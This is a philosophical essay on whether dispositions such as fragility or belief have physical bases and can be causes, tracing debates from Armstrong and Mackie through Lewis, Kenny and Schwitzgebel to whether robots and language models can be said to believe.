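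Such an exception would be two people who were exactly alike in every other respect, down to the last synapse, although only one of them could read French. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman discusses J. L. Mackie's general version of this case, in which two objects have the same intrinsic properties but different dispositions. Hoffman holds that, necessarily, a physical object has its dispositions in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. A materialist about the mind doesn't need this to be a necessary truth. It is enough that nobody has ever found such a pair of people, and that everything known about learning and brain damage counts against there being one.

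Cummins made the more limited claim that if an object can *acquire or lose* a disposition, the disposition must have a basis specifiable in non-dispositional terms. This covers a person's knowledge of French, which is learned and may be forgotten, but not an electron's charge, which the electron never acquires. When someone learns French, it is natural to ask what changed. The change does not prove that there is a basis, since a defender of bare dispositions could answer that only the disposition changed. But that answer would be strange, given how much else learning a language changes in the brain.

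Armstrong's conclusion about minds can therefore be true even if his general claim about dispositions is false, but he would then have to rely on physiology to show that there is an inner state.

### The exchange in *Analysis*

Even if every mental disposition has a basis in the brain, we can still ask whether the disposition is that basis and whether it causes anything. Philosophers argued about this in the journal *Analysis* soon after Armstrong's book appeared. Roger Squires opened the exchange with *Are Dispositions Causes?* (1968). L. Stevenson, who thought it was for science to determine whether every disposition has a basis, published a paper with the same title the next year, and David Coder's *Some Misconceptions about Dispositions* (1969) appeared beside it. Armstrong replied in *Dispositions are causes* (1969), which contained his early appeal to truthmakers.

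Cummins returned to the exchange five years later in *Dispositions, states and causes*. He thought Armstrong came out well ahead, though Armstrong's arguments were not always the better ones, and that Armstrong's position needed changing for reasons his critics had missed. Cummins saw no objection to identifying a particular object's disposition with its underlying state, if there is one, but he argued that dispositions are not causes "except in a derivative sense".

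These two claims look inconsistent, because if the glass's fragility is its bonding and the bonding causes the breaking, then the fragility causes the breaking. Perhaps the word "derivative" removes the conflict. If the mayor is also the village baker, and the baker's oven burns down the street, then the mayor burned down the street, but not as mayor. In the same way, the fragility would cause the breaking only because it happens to be the bonding.

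### Three theses about dispositions

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, took a harder line. They held that:

- every disposition has a causal basis (the causal thesis);
- the disposition is distinct from its basis (the distinctness thesis);
- the disposition does not cause anything (the impotence thesis).

They defined a causal basis as the property of an object that, together with the triggering circumstance, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. For dispositions that are a matter of chance, such as a radium atom's disposition to decay, they required only that the basis be causally sufficient for a certain chance of the manifestation.

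They argued for the causal thesis by supposing that determinism is true and that something knocks an object. The laws and circumstances then determine whether it breaks. If it doesn't break, it is not fragile. If it does, something was causally sufficient for the breaking, so a fragile object must have a causal basis for its fragility.

An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out two gaps in this argument. A fragile cup in thick packing may survive a knock, so a thing that doesn't break may still be fragile. Determinism guarantees only that something was sufficient for the breaking, and that could have been a long chain of earlier events rather than a property of the cup. The argument also allows a disposition to be its own basis, which Prior and her colleagues needed the distinctness thesis to rule out.

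Their main argument for distinctness uses the fact that different things are fragile for different reasons. Take a wine glass and a dry biscuit. The glass breaks because of the irregular arrangement of its atoms, which we can call G. The biscuit breaks because its crumbs hold together only weakly, which we can call B. Now suppose that a disposition is identical with its basis:

1. The basis of the glass's fragility is G, so fragility = G.
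2. The basis of the biscuit's fragility is B, so fragility = B.
3. If two things are each identical with a third, they are identical with each other, so G = B.
4. But G is not B, because the biscuit has B and lacks G.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false. Prior concluded that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having *some* property or other that leads to breaking. The glass and the biscuit share this property although they share neither G nor B.

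They adapted another argument from Saul Kripke. Suppose that "fragility" and "G" are names, each of which picks out the same property in every possible situation. Then if fragility is G, it could not have been anything else. But the state responsible for breaking could have been something else, as Armstrong said. Armstrong could reject the supposition. If "fragility" works like "the winning number", it picks out one property but would have picked out another if things had gone differently.

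The impotence thesis follows from the other two by what is now called an exclusion argument. As far as the glass's properties go, the basis is enough to explain why the glass broke, so there is, in their words, "nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". Fragility is one of those other properties, so it plays no causal role in the breaking.

If this applies to the mind, it would undo Armstrong's work. If believing that the pub is open is the property of having some state with a certain role, then the neural state, not the believing, causes Mellor to go to the pub. This is a worry only for functionalists who identify a mental state with the role property rather than with the state that occupies the role.

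### Whether two properties can share the work

The exclusion argument assumes that the basis and the disposition cannot both cause the same breaking. Jonathan Schaffer denies this, and thinks that effects routinely have more than one sufficient cause. When a large round rock goes through a window, each half would have been enough to break the window, and it would be silly to conclude that one half did nothing.

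Schaffer's example helps, but the two halves of a rock are separate objects that both strike the glass, while fragility strikes nothing and comes automatically with the bonding. Stephen Yablo's treatment of mental causes fits the relation between fragility and bonding better. In his best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it red, and so enough for the peck. But the pigeon would have pecked at crimson just as readily, so it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet. The triangle's redness seems a better candidate for the cause. By the same reasoning, Mellor's belief that the pub was open is a better candidate for the cause of his going there than the exact state of his neurons, because he would have gone even if some of them had been in a slightly different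 state.

An older worry is that dispositions are too closely tied to their manifestations to cause them. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Mackie argued that if a disposition were distinct from its basis, the disposition and the trigger together would logically guarantee the manifestation, and a cause does not logically guarantee its effect. Since he thought dispositions are causes by their nature, he concluded that they are identical with their bases.

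Mellor replied that Mackie had picked the wrong effect. When someone drops a fragile cup, its fragility is one of the causes of its breaking. The fragility does not cause it to be the case that the cup would break if dropped. In Mellor's example, someone puts a twisted metal rod into liquid helium. The cold makes the rod brittle, and then its brittleness makes it break. The brittleness seems to be a cause here, so we would need the exclusion argument to show that only the change in the metal's structure did the causing.

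### Identity within a kind, and identity of instances

Defenders of identity have two ways to answer the argument about the glass and the biscuit. The first is Lewis's, which says that fragility in glass is G and fragility in biscuits is B. Armstrong's talk of contingent identity also allows this answer. The contradiction then disappears, because "fragility" refers to a different property in each step. Lewis treated bicycle locks and pain the same way. As a result, the glass and the biscuit do not share a property called fragility, although one can still say that they share the second-order property of having some state that leads to breaking. John Heil readily accepts this result. He thinks that "fragile" is an imprecise word for a range of similar properties, and that we should not expect a single property for every word.

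Stephen Mumford prefers to identify instances of properties, so that *this glass's* fragility is the same thing as this glass's being G, even though fragility in general is not the same property as G. He holds that dispositional and categorical words are two ways of picking out the properties of things, and that neither is more basic. Armstrong moved in this direction too. In a later preface to his book, he admitted that he had missed the possibility that different kinds of physical state might fill the role of a single kind of mental state, and he was content to say that each particular mental state is physical.

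Ryder, in *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford's Dispositions*, finds the resulting picture bizarre. Properties here are universals, features that many things can share. Fragility and G must be two universals, because the biscuit has one without the other. Yet the glass is supposed to have only one instance, which is an instance of both. Prior had already complained that she could not tell what an "instance" was if this was possible. Her complaint is fair if an instance is just a particular thing's having a property, since the glass's having fragility and its having G would then be as different as fragility and G are. Mumford needs another account of instances, and Ryder suggests that he would do better to adopt a view closer to Martin's, on which every property is both dispositional and qualitative.

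Niall Paterson argued in 2021 that moving to instances does not even avoid the original problem, because one object can have two bases for the same disposition at once. In Mackie's earlier example, a cloth absorbs water partly because its fibres soak it up and partly because the spaces between them hold it. Paterson's own example is a vial containing two poisons, each enough to kill. If the vial's poisonousness is identical with its containing the first poison and also with its containing the second, the contradiction about the glass and the biscuit arises again for a single object.

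If the vial's poisonousness is its containing both poisons together, then it can fail to cause the death of someone who drinks from the vial. Suppose Jones is immune to the first poison and Smith to the second, and both drink from the vial and die. Only the second poison killed Jones and only the first killed Smith, so the combination caused neither death. The vial's poisonousness might instead be its containing one poison *or* the other. Paterson replies that anyone willing to accept such either-or properties could have used them for fragility in the first place, without talking about instances.

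Paterson has a good case against identifying instances *in order to* escape the argument about different bases. The case is weaker against identity as Lewis understood it, because Lewis could say it is indeterminate which poison "the vial's poisonousness" names and still hold that one poison killed Jones and the other killed Smith. The same might be true of belief. Someone may remember an address both by the look of the street and by a rhyme, with a separate trace in the brain for each. It would then be indeterminate which trace was the belief, even though it was clear which one guided the person home on a foggy night.

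### Explaining without causing

Jackson, who had helped to argue that dispositions are impotent, later worked out with Philip Pettit why it is still useful to mention them. Suppose people in an audience are coughing, and Fred's coughs annoy the conductor. The fact that *some people* are coughing ensures that somebody's coughing will annoy the conductor, though that fact makes no noise of its own. It also lets us infer that the conductor would still have been annoyed if Fred had swapped seats with another cougher. Jackson and Pettit say that the general fact "programs for" the annoyance, much as a computer program ensures that some electronic process will produce a result without itself being one of those processes.

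Fragility explains why a glass breaks by ensuring that the glass has some property that makes it break when struck. Jackson adds that this explanation is not empty, because it attributes the breaking to the glass's own nature and not to some peculiarity in the way it was struck. Citing opium's dormitive virtue to explain why someone fell asleep after taking it is informative too, if only slightly, because the person might have been tired already.

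This account can also deal with the man who wants both to have lunch and to avoid a visitor, but goes to the pub only for the lunch. On the role version of functionalism, each desire is the property of having some state with a certain role, and he has both properties. His desire for lunch explains his going because the state occupying that desire's role is the one that moved him. So Jackson and Pettit can separate the reason he acted on from the one he merely had, but only by appealing to the underlying causes. Ryle might like the idea that "he went because he was hungry" does not report a cause, but he could not accept the account, because it makes that sentence true only if there was a cause.

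Someone who thinks that their beliefs cause their actions may be disappointed by the view that a belief only ensures that something else causes them. They can still hold that beliefs are causes if they follow Lewis in identifying the belief with the state that occupies its causal role, or follow Yablo in rejecting the exclusion argument. All of these views agree that some inner state causes the action and that the belief does more than accompany it. They disagree about whether the word "belief" names that state.

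### Mellor's objection to brain states

Mellor's own reason for denying that any brain state is a belief was that a brain state's effects depend on the states that accompany it. In an example from his 2015 talk, coming to believe that a pub, the Free Press, is open makes him want to go there, but only because he also wants a drink and believes that the pub has the drink he wants. If the belief depends on a brain state B and the new desire on a brain state D, then B leads to D only when many other brain states accompany it. Mellor concludes that being in B does not guarantee having the belief, and that it is a mistake to identify the two.

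Mellor compares the mistake with Kripke's claim that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. A molecule momentarily at rest has no kinetic energy, yet it is not at absolute zero. Radiation can have a temperature without containing any molecules. Mellor concludes that temperature belongs to the gas and kinetic energy to its molecules, and that the physical law connects the values of two different properties. He thinks Armstrong should have said something similar about the mind. Whether someone has a given belief depends on the properties and relations of their brain cells, just as whether water is liquid or vapour depends on its temperature and pressure.

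The comparison damages Armstrong's argument less than it seems to. A *mean* kinetic energy is a property of the whole collection of molecules, so Kripke need not say that a single molecule has a temperature. The case of radiation is like that of the glass and the biscuit, and Lewis would say that temperature in gases is one thing and temperature in radiation another.

A defender of Armstrong can also question whether a state with different companions must have a different role. The role of the belief that the pub is open is to produce a certain desire given thirst, a different one given hunger, and perhaps none in someone who has sworn off pubs. B can keep this pattern of conditional effects while its companions change, just as a key can open a certain lock whether or not anyone turns it. Mellor's point then applies only to changes that alter the pattern, such as a rewiring of the brain that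 connected B to quite different states. After such a change, it would be reasonable to say that B was no longer the belief that the pub is open.

The truthmaker must then include the wiring as well as B, but B can still be the belief. Similarly, if the winning number is 17, then 17 and the winning number are the same number, even though 17 does not by itself make it true that 17 won. The draw helped make that true, just as the wiring helps make it true that B is the belief.

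Mellor would still say that the believing belongs to the person and B to some of the person's cells. But his alternative is open to the exclusion argument that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson used against fragility. He holds that his believing sent him to the pub, that the believing is not any state of his brain, and that what he believes depends on his brain cells. Yet those cells seem enough to account for every movement of his legs. He cannot reply, as Armstrong and Lewis could, that the belief and the brain state are the same cause.

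## Whether it matters what kind of basis there is

Two pupils can both immediately say that seven eights are fifty-six. One has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve twelves, and the other knows how to multiply. Most teachers would distinguish between the states these pupils are in, but Armstrong's argument applies equally to both. Each pupil is disposed to give the right answer, so each must be in some state that accounts for this.

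The same gap appears when anyone uses the argument to decide whether something has a mind. A person, an octopus or a computer program that is disposed to behave intelligently has some basis for that disposition. Someone who concludes that the program understands what it is doing must add that any basis will do, while someone who concludes that it does not must add that only a certain kind will do and that the program has a different kind. Neither addition follows from what Armstrong and Lewis said about dispositions.

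Philosophers have proposed that a single state must lie behind everything the believer says and does, that the basis must represent the world as a sentence or a map does, or that a believer must have conscious experience. The two pupils are a poor test of these proposals because they also differ in what they would do. Only one of them could work out thirteen times fourteen if the teacher asked. A better test is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up all its replies in an enormous stored table. Even if it converses well, it seems to many people to have the wrong kind of basis.

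### Wittgenstein on continuing a series

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the rule and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The second person may have tried formulas until *n*² + *n* − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or only felt that it was easy. In each case they can go on to write 41.

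Understanding the series cannot just be having the formula come to mind, because the formula could come to mind without the person understanding. Wittgenstein considered looking for a hidden process behind the formula. He objected that even if he found something that happened in every case of understanding, he would have no reason to call it the understanding. He also asked how he would know what to look for.

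Wittgenstein raised a related objection in section 149. He wrote that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of mind are thinking of a state of a mental apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains how someone manages to recite it. But such a state ought to have two criteria, what the apparatus does and how it is built, and we should be able to know how it is built apart from what it does. We can tell that a clock's spring is wound by watching the hands move or by opening the back. With the alphabet, we have only what people do, such as reciting it, and teachers find out whether children know it without examining any apparatus.

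This is a fair complaint about anyone who talks of mental mechanisms without being able to describe one, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever describe one. Armstrong could accept the demand for two criteria, since he too wanted a description of the basis that did not mention the disposition. He thought brain scientists would supply it, as biochemists had for the gene.

But if scientists did find the usual construction, the two criteria could conflict, because someone might continue every series correctly and still have an unusual brain. Wittgenstein insisted that the application "is still a criterion" of understanding, and a teacher would probably not fail this pupil because of a brain scan.

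### Ability, exercise and vehicle

Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, uses a car to explain how abilities are related to mechanisms. A car has the ability to slow down when the driver presses the brake pedal, and it exercises that ability whenever it slows down in this way. Kenny calls the brake mechanism the *vehicle* of the ability, meaning the part or feature that enables the car to slow down. (The term is unrelated to the example being a car.) A vehicle is something concrete, whereas an ability has no length, breadth or location.

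The mind's possessor is a human being, and its vehicle is the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Kenny thinks philosophers are always tempted to reduce abilities to something more tangible. Behaviourists reduce the mind to its exercises, and materialists reduce it to its vehicle. He thinks identifying the mind with the brain is a category mistake, because it treats a capacity as a material object. When someone records a concert on tape, the change in the tape is not a memory of the concert.

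Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, draws the same distinctions and adds that an ability also differs from the conditions for using it. Someone who has no compass, or has broken both hands, may still know how to do a geometrical construction. But Glock thinks some of Kenny's allies go too far in denying that the brain is the organ of cognition.

Armstrong and Lewis have a good reply to the charge that they confuse an ability with its vehicle. They identified a belief with a *state* of the brain, and a state is not a material object. As Kistler explains in *The Material Mind*, identifying a disposition with its basis gives it whatever causal power the basis has. On this view, "the car's ability to slow down" picks out a state of the brakes by what it does, and a mechanic's description picks out the same state by how the brakes work. Having two descriptions doesn't show that there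 are two states, any more than it did with Lewis's bicycle lock.

Lewis could also accept most of Kenny's distinction, because Kenny's abilities resemble the attribute of *having* pain, which Lewis thought a person and an octopus could share. An electric car that brakes by using its motor as a generator has the same ability to slow down as a car with disc brakes, but the ability has a different physical basis, which Kenny calls its "vehicle". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the word "ability" refers to the shared attribute or the particular state underlying it.

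Kenny's account suggests that the kind of vehicle does not matter. In *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* (2010), he defines an ability by its possessor and its exercises, and does not include its vehicle. He does restrict who can possess mental abilities, because he agrees with Wittgenstein that we can say that something sees or is conscious only if it is a human being or resembles one. But Wittgenstein meant resemblance in behaviour, so this does not obviously exclude a machine that behaved enough like us.

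Wittgenstein even questioned whether a mental ability needs a vehicle at all. He asked why, when he recognised a man he had met years before and remembered his name, there had to be a cause of this in his nervous system. If the idea that there might be no such cause upset our concept of causality, he thought it was high time that something did. Kenny admits he cannot reconcile this with his own understanding of causality. His unease seems justified, since some people lose the ability to recognise faces after damage to particular parts of the brain.

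### One state behind speech and action

Armstrong and Lewis required the basis to have the right causal role, whatever it was made of. On their view, a belief affects both what people say and what they do. Owens thinks this means that whether people have beliefs depends on what neuroscience finds, for a reason he takes from Stephen Stich. In 1983, Stich pointed out that a mind could keep "two sets of books", with one group of states responsible for talking and another for everything else. No single state would then have the whole role of a belief.

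Owens uses two kinds of evidence to make this plausible. In 1970, Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave placebo pills to people with insomnia. Those who were told the pill would relieve their symptoms took longer than usual to fall asleep, and those who were told it would worsen them fell asleep sooner. The experimenters had predicted this, reasoning that people who are still restless after a calming pill will conclude that their thoughts must be especially troubling. The participants talked about how troubling their thoughts had been, but they didn't believe the pill had anything to do with it.

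The other evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed one patient a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere received, and a chicken's claw that only his left hemisphere received. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, then chose a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere controls speech, and he explained the choice by saying that people use shovels to clean out chicken coops.

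The insomnia study is weak support for the view that people have one belief for talking and another for acting. It shows that people can be wrong about why they slept badly, which does not require two separate beliefs. The surgical patient is a much better example, but a rare one. Most people who say that the shop is shut also don't go there, and the obvious explanation is that their words and actions have a common cause.

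Suppose, however, that everyone had two stores of information that always agreed. Nobody would conclude that people have no beliefs. We care whether there is one store or two mainly because two could come to disagree, and then what people say would be a poor guide to what they do. That is a reason to want to know about the mechanism, but not a reason to define belief as requiring a single store.

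### Superficialism

Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that something, such as a brain, accounts for what believers do, but he denies that what they believe depends on how it works. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revulsion at the sight of them and to think less of a friend who buys a pair, though a person who wants to put off a suitor might wear them *because* they are hideous. On his view, anyone who robustly has this pattern of dispositions has the belief, whatever produces the pattern.

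Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts presumably have something in their brains that makes them outgoing, but people count as extraverts because of how they act and feel. If two people both acted and felt the way extraverts do, we would call them both extraverts even if their brains worked quite differently.

This sounds like Ryle, and Schwitzgebel credits Ryle with inspiring it. But philosophers who treat belief as a set of dispositions disagree about which ones to include. A behaviourist includes only dispositions to behave, while Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, includes three kinds. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to feel surprised if it is empty, and to infer that there is beer in the house. Going to the fridge is behaviour, the surprise is partly a conscious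 experience, and the inference is a change in what the person thinks. Schwitzgebel allows for exceptions, so a man who is too stingy to offer his guests a beer can still believe he has some.

Schwitzgebel also holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, and that people can have part of the pattern and so fall between believing and not believing. A mother may sincerely say that her son doesn't smoke marijuana and yet feel suspicious whenever he comes home with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described everything she is disposed to do, feel and think, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

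One of Schwitzgebel's arguments for superficialism appeals to intuitions about cases. He imagines an alien, internally as different from us as possible, that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils, says something rude about them and thinks less of anyone who would wear them. We would naturally say that the alien thinks the dungarees are hideous. But the example supports superficialism less than it seems to, because someone who thinks that beliefs require inner representations can agree about the alien and add that it must represent dungarees in some unfamiliar form, or it could not have reacted so intelligently.

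His argument from the purpose of the word "belief" is better. Suppose scientists found that your friend Trina had the usual human architecture and your friend Jordan did not, although both would say, do and feel the same things about dungarees. If we decided that only Trina "believes" that dungarees are hideous, we would soon want another word for what she and Jordan have in common. We would use that word far more than "believes", because we usually want to know things like which present a friend would enjoy, and we seldom know how our friends' brains work.

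### Robots, language models and experience

Dispositionalists give different answers about machines depending on which dispositions they think matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a view "wide" if it requires a subject to be disposed to have conscious experiences and "narrow" if it does not. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true.

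Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to the "language agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent combines a language model with a file in which a program records the agent's goals and observations as English sentences. The program selects relevant sentences and gives them to the model, which produces a plan. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went around a simulated town, invited residents and asked them what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on a narrow view, such agents have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's wide view, they are at most borderline believers if they have no experiences.

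Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. In the meantime, he proposes the word "belief\*" for a state that has everything belief requires except the experience. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely denies it, usually draws the obvious conclusions from it and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. In March 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to credit the models of that time with beliefs\* on such matters, though they did much better with common knowledge.

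Schwitzgebel thinks talk of belief will be practically unavoidable for robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. We would naturally explain this by saying the robot thought the pills were still there. He expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk, and the meaning of "belief" to change accordingly.

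Schwitzgebel's view is less superficial than its name suggests because it includes experience. Whether a robot would feel surprised at an empty drawer may depend on how it works inside. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels at which one could describe a system, from its behaviour to its relations with its environment. They argue that much of the disagreement about AI consciousness concerns which level matters. When they combined different assumptions about which level matters with different readings of the evidence, their probabilities that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as estimates. If experience does depend on internal organisation, Schwitzgebel cannot ignore a robot's mechanism when asking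 whether it has a belief, though he can when asking whether it has a belief\*.

### Stored contents

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content and to use it in the right way. Jerry Fodor, who gave the view its most influential form, thought of these representations as sentences in a "language of thought", built from parts that also occur in other thoughts. This explains why someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. If each thought were an unrelated set of dispositions, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities go together.

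Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that Schwitzgebel describes a pattern that only stored representations can explain. They ask what the categorical basis of a belief could be. If it is neural, they say, there seems to be no type of brain state that everyone with the belief shares, so a general account would have to list an enormous number of possible states. Such a list could not explain why beliefs reliably and predictably affect behaviour. If the basis is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, and the dispositionalist has then accepted the rival theory.

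Lewis would have found the neural option less hopeless, since he allowed that pain might be a different neural state in different people. A neural state can make one person go to the fridge even if no other brain has a state quite like it. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that we would still not have explained what all these people have in common beyond going to the fridge.

One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the representations. Someone following the negative instruction recognises a spade as a spade, and then has to convert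 this into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that the two groups had dispositions to sort at different speeds, but this only restates the result.

In another experiment, on inference, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed up a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing up an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. We might expect a mere association between the two numbers to work in both directions, so the result suggests that the brain was using the "if … then" structure of the sentence.

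Schwitzgebel objects that if every belief is a stored representation, there should be a definite answer to whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than eleven and fewer than 127. He finds this implausible. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments can test which of these beliefs are stored, because people generally take longer to infer something than to retrieve it. They add that someone may store a belief where only some mental processes can use it. On their account, the suspicious mother has two conflicting beliefs in separate stores.

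This is good evidence that human beings have structured representations, but weaker evidence that belief requires them. A card sorter's brain might handle negation so quickly that she sorted at full speed on either instruction. She could still believe that her task was to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, and would say so if asked. Ordinary people's slowness shows how they carry out the task, but it is not part of having the belief.

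Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that the negative form of her representation is essential, even if slowness is not. More generally, they hold that the best scientific explanations of belief settle what belief is. Schwitzgebel answers that a science of human belief covers only one kind of believer, and that a definition that depended on the details of human minds would exclude aliens and machines before anyone had examined them.

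Park's language agents present the opposite problem for representationalists. These agents do store sentences, in a file that anyone can read. But a stored sentence would have no effect if the program never passed it to the model, so storing a sentence is not enough for belief. The sentence must also play the right role in what the agent infers and does. Representationalists accept this, so they too need an account of the pattern that Schwitzgebel describes, although unlike him they also require a representation.

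### Armstrong's maps

Armstrong had his own view about the kind of basis a belief has. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he developed Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to a map. A person's beliefs about particular things form a map of the world, including the person's own place in it. General beliefs are dispositions to extend the map. For example, someone who believes that arsenic is poisonous will mark a cup as dangerous when they come to believe it contains arsenic. By this time Armstrong also thought that beliefs differed from ordinary dispositions in three ways, though Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, rejects all three.

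The idea that beliefs are like maps is a further claim, separate from Armstrong's argument about dispositions. Whatever makes a glass fragile need not represent anything, but a map has parts that stand for parts of the world, and it is useful only to someone who steers by it. The idea brings Armstrong close to the representationalists without committing him to sentences in the head.

Maps account for the planets example rather well. A map with eight planets on it already shows that there are fewer than nine and fewer than 127, so nobody has to store these facts separately. Maps also explain why learning one thing can change so much behaviour at once. A driver who marks a bridge as closed will avoid it on every route, including routes they have never planned before. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man reads an email about a closed bridge but sets off towards the bridge the next morning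 anyway, as if he had stored the email without correcting his map.

But some beliefs are hard to represent on a map. A map can show that a spy is in Paris, but it cannot easily show that she is in either Paris or Rome, or that if she is in Rome then someone has betrayed her. Sentences can easily express both. Armstrong's dispositions to extend the map might cover some of these cases, but then the map alone would not fully account for what someone believes.

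Someone could also find their way without a map, by following a separate list of directions for every journey. But the directions would fail when a road on the route closed, unless the list covered that closure too. A list that never failed would have to cover every combination of closures, which would make it as absurdly large as the table in Block's machine. So when a person or a robot copes with many closures that nobody could have prepared them for, something like a map is by far the best explanation, whether or not a map is part of what belief is.

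### Mechanism as evidence and as part of understanding

The teacher with two pupils can't test them on every possible multiplication. But if one pupil's exercise book shows the steps of long multiplication, the teacher can expect that pupil to get 13 × 14 right without asking. Here the mechanism matters as *evidence* about untested behaviour. It can also matter as *part of what understanding is*. A teacher who thought this might deny that a pupil understood multiplication, even while expecting that pupil to get every answer right.

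Everyone discussed here can accept that mechanisms are evidence. Ryle said that a disposition statement licenses inferences about what someone will do, and his view allows discoveries about the brain to support such a statement. Kenny distinguishes symptoms, which we learn from experience to associate with something, from criteria, which are part of what we mean by it. A red sky at night is a symptom of good weather the next day, while sunshine and a clear sky are criteria for good weather. Singing "Adeste Fideles" from memory is a criterion of knowing it, whereas a finding about the brain would be a symptom. Schwitzgebel says that we care about deep architecture only insofar as it supports the actions, feelings and inferences we care about.

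Suppose we knew everything a machine would do in every possible situation. We would no longer need its mechanism as evidence about its behaviour, so we can use this case to see who also thinks the mechanism is part of understanding. Ryle would say that no question remained about whether the machine understood arithmetic. Kenny might ask whether it was the kind of thing that can have mental abilities, but he would not ask about the vehicle of those abilities. If the question was whether the machine *believed* something, Schwitzgebel would still want to know whether it had the right experiences, but he would study the mechanism only to find that out.

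Armstrong and Lewis would also ask whether the machine has an inner state with the right causes and effects, because that is what they take a belief to be. Two machines could behave alike in every situation even though only one had such a state. It would not matter to either philosopher whether the state was neural or electronic, but Lewis would also consider what it typically does in other machines of the same kind. Armstrong's 1973 account adds that the state should be part of a map. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the most. The machine would need representations with the right contents, and it would have to acquire, store and change them according to the laws that psychologists discover about belief.

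Nobody can test a machine in every possible situation, so even a superficialist like Schwitzgebel has good reason to look inside it. If engineers discovered that a program had been answering arithmetic questions from a table, he would expect it to fail on sums outside the table, and would change his mind about what it believed\* for that reason. If the table turned out to cover every sum anyone could ever ask, he would have no reason to change his mind, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still have one.

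## What behaviour alone shows about belief in language models

A language model is a network of numerical weights. Engineers train it first to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text, and then to give useful answers. If a model answers that a bridge is safe, a follower of Ryle will want to know much more before saying that the model believes this. The model might answer differently if the question were reworded, or it might call the bridge safe and then plan a delivery route that avoids it.

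If dispositions are enough for belief, good evidence of belief in a language model would be a stable pattern across many kinds of answers and decisions. The pattern should also let an observer predict what the model will do in new cases, because it is easy to find some pattern in a finished record.

### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett made prediction and explanation central to what belief is. On their view, called interpretationism, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent who has them. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave a version for language models, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

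Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think interpretationism differs mainly in emphasis from a dispositional account that leaves out conscious experience. Interpretationists stress what we gain by attributing the belief or desire. For example, if we did not say that the agent in the simulated town wants to hold a Valentine's Day party, we would have a long list of its conversations and little to connect them.

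Predictability alone does not show that something has beliefs, since a tide table predicts the sea very well and nobody thinks the sea has beliefs. Wilder, a computer scientist, argues in a blog post that we also need a standard of rationality, because any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. For example, a man who stands in the rain without a coat may want to get wet, or he may think the sun is shining.

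Decision theory offers one such standard. Leonard Savage proved that an agent with coherent enough preferences chooses as if it gave each possible state of the world a probability and picked the option with the best expected result. We can call those probabilities the agent's degrees of belief.

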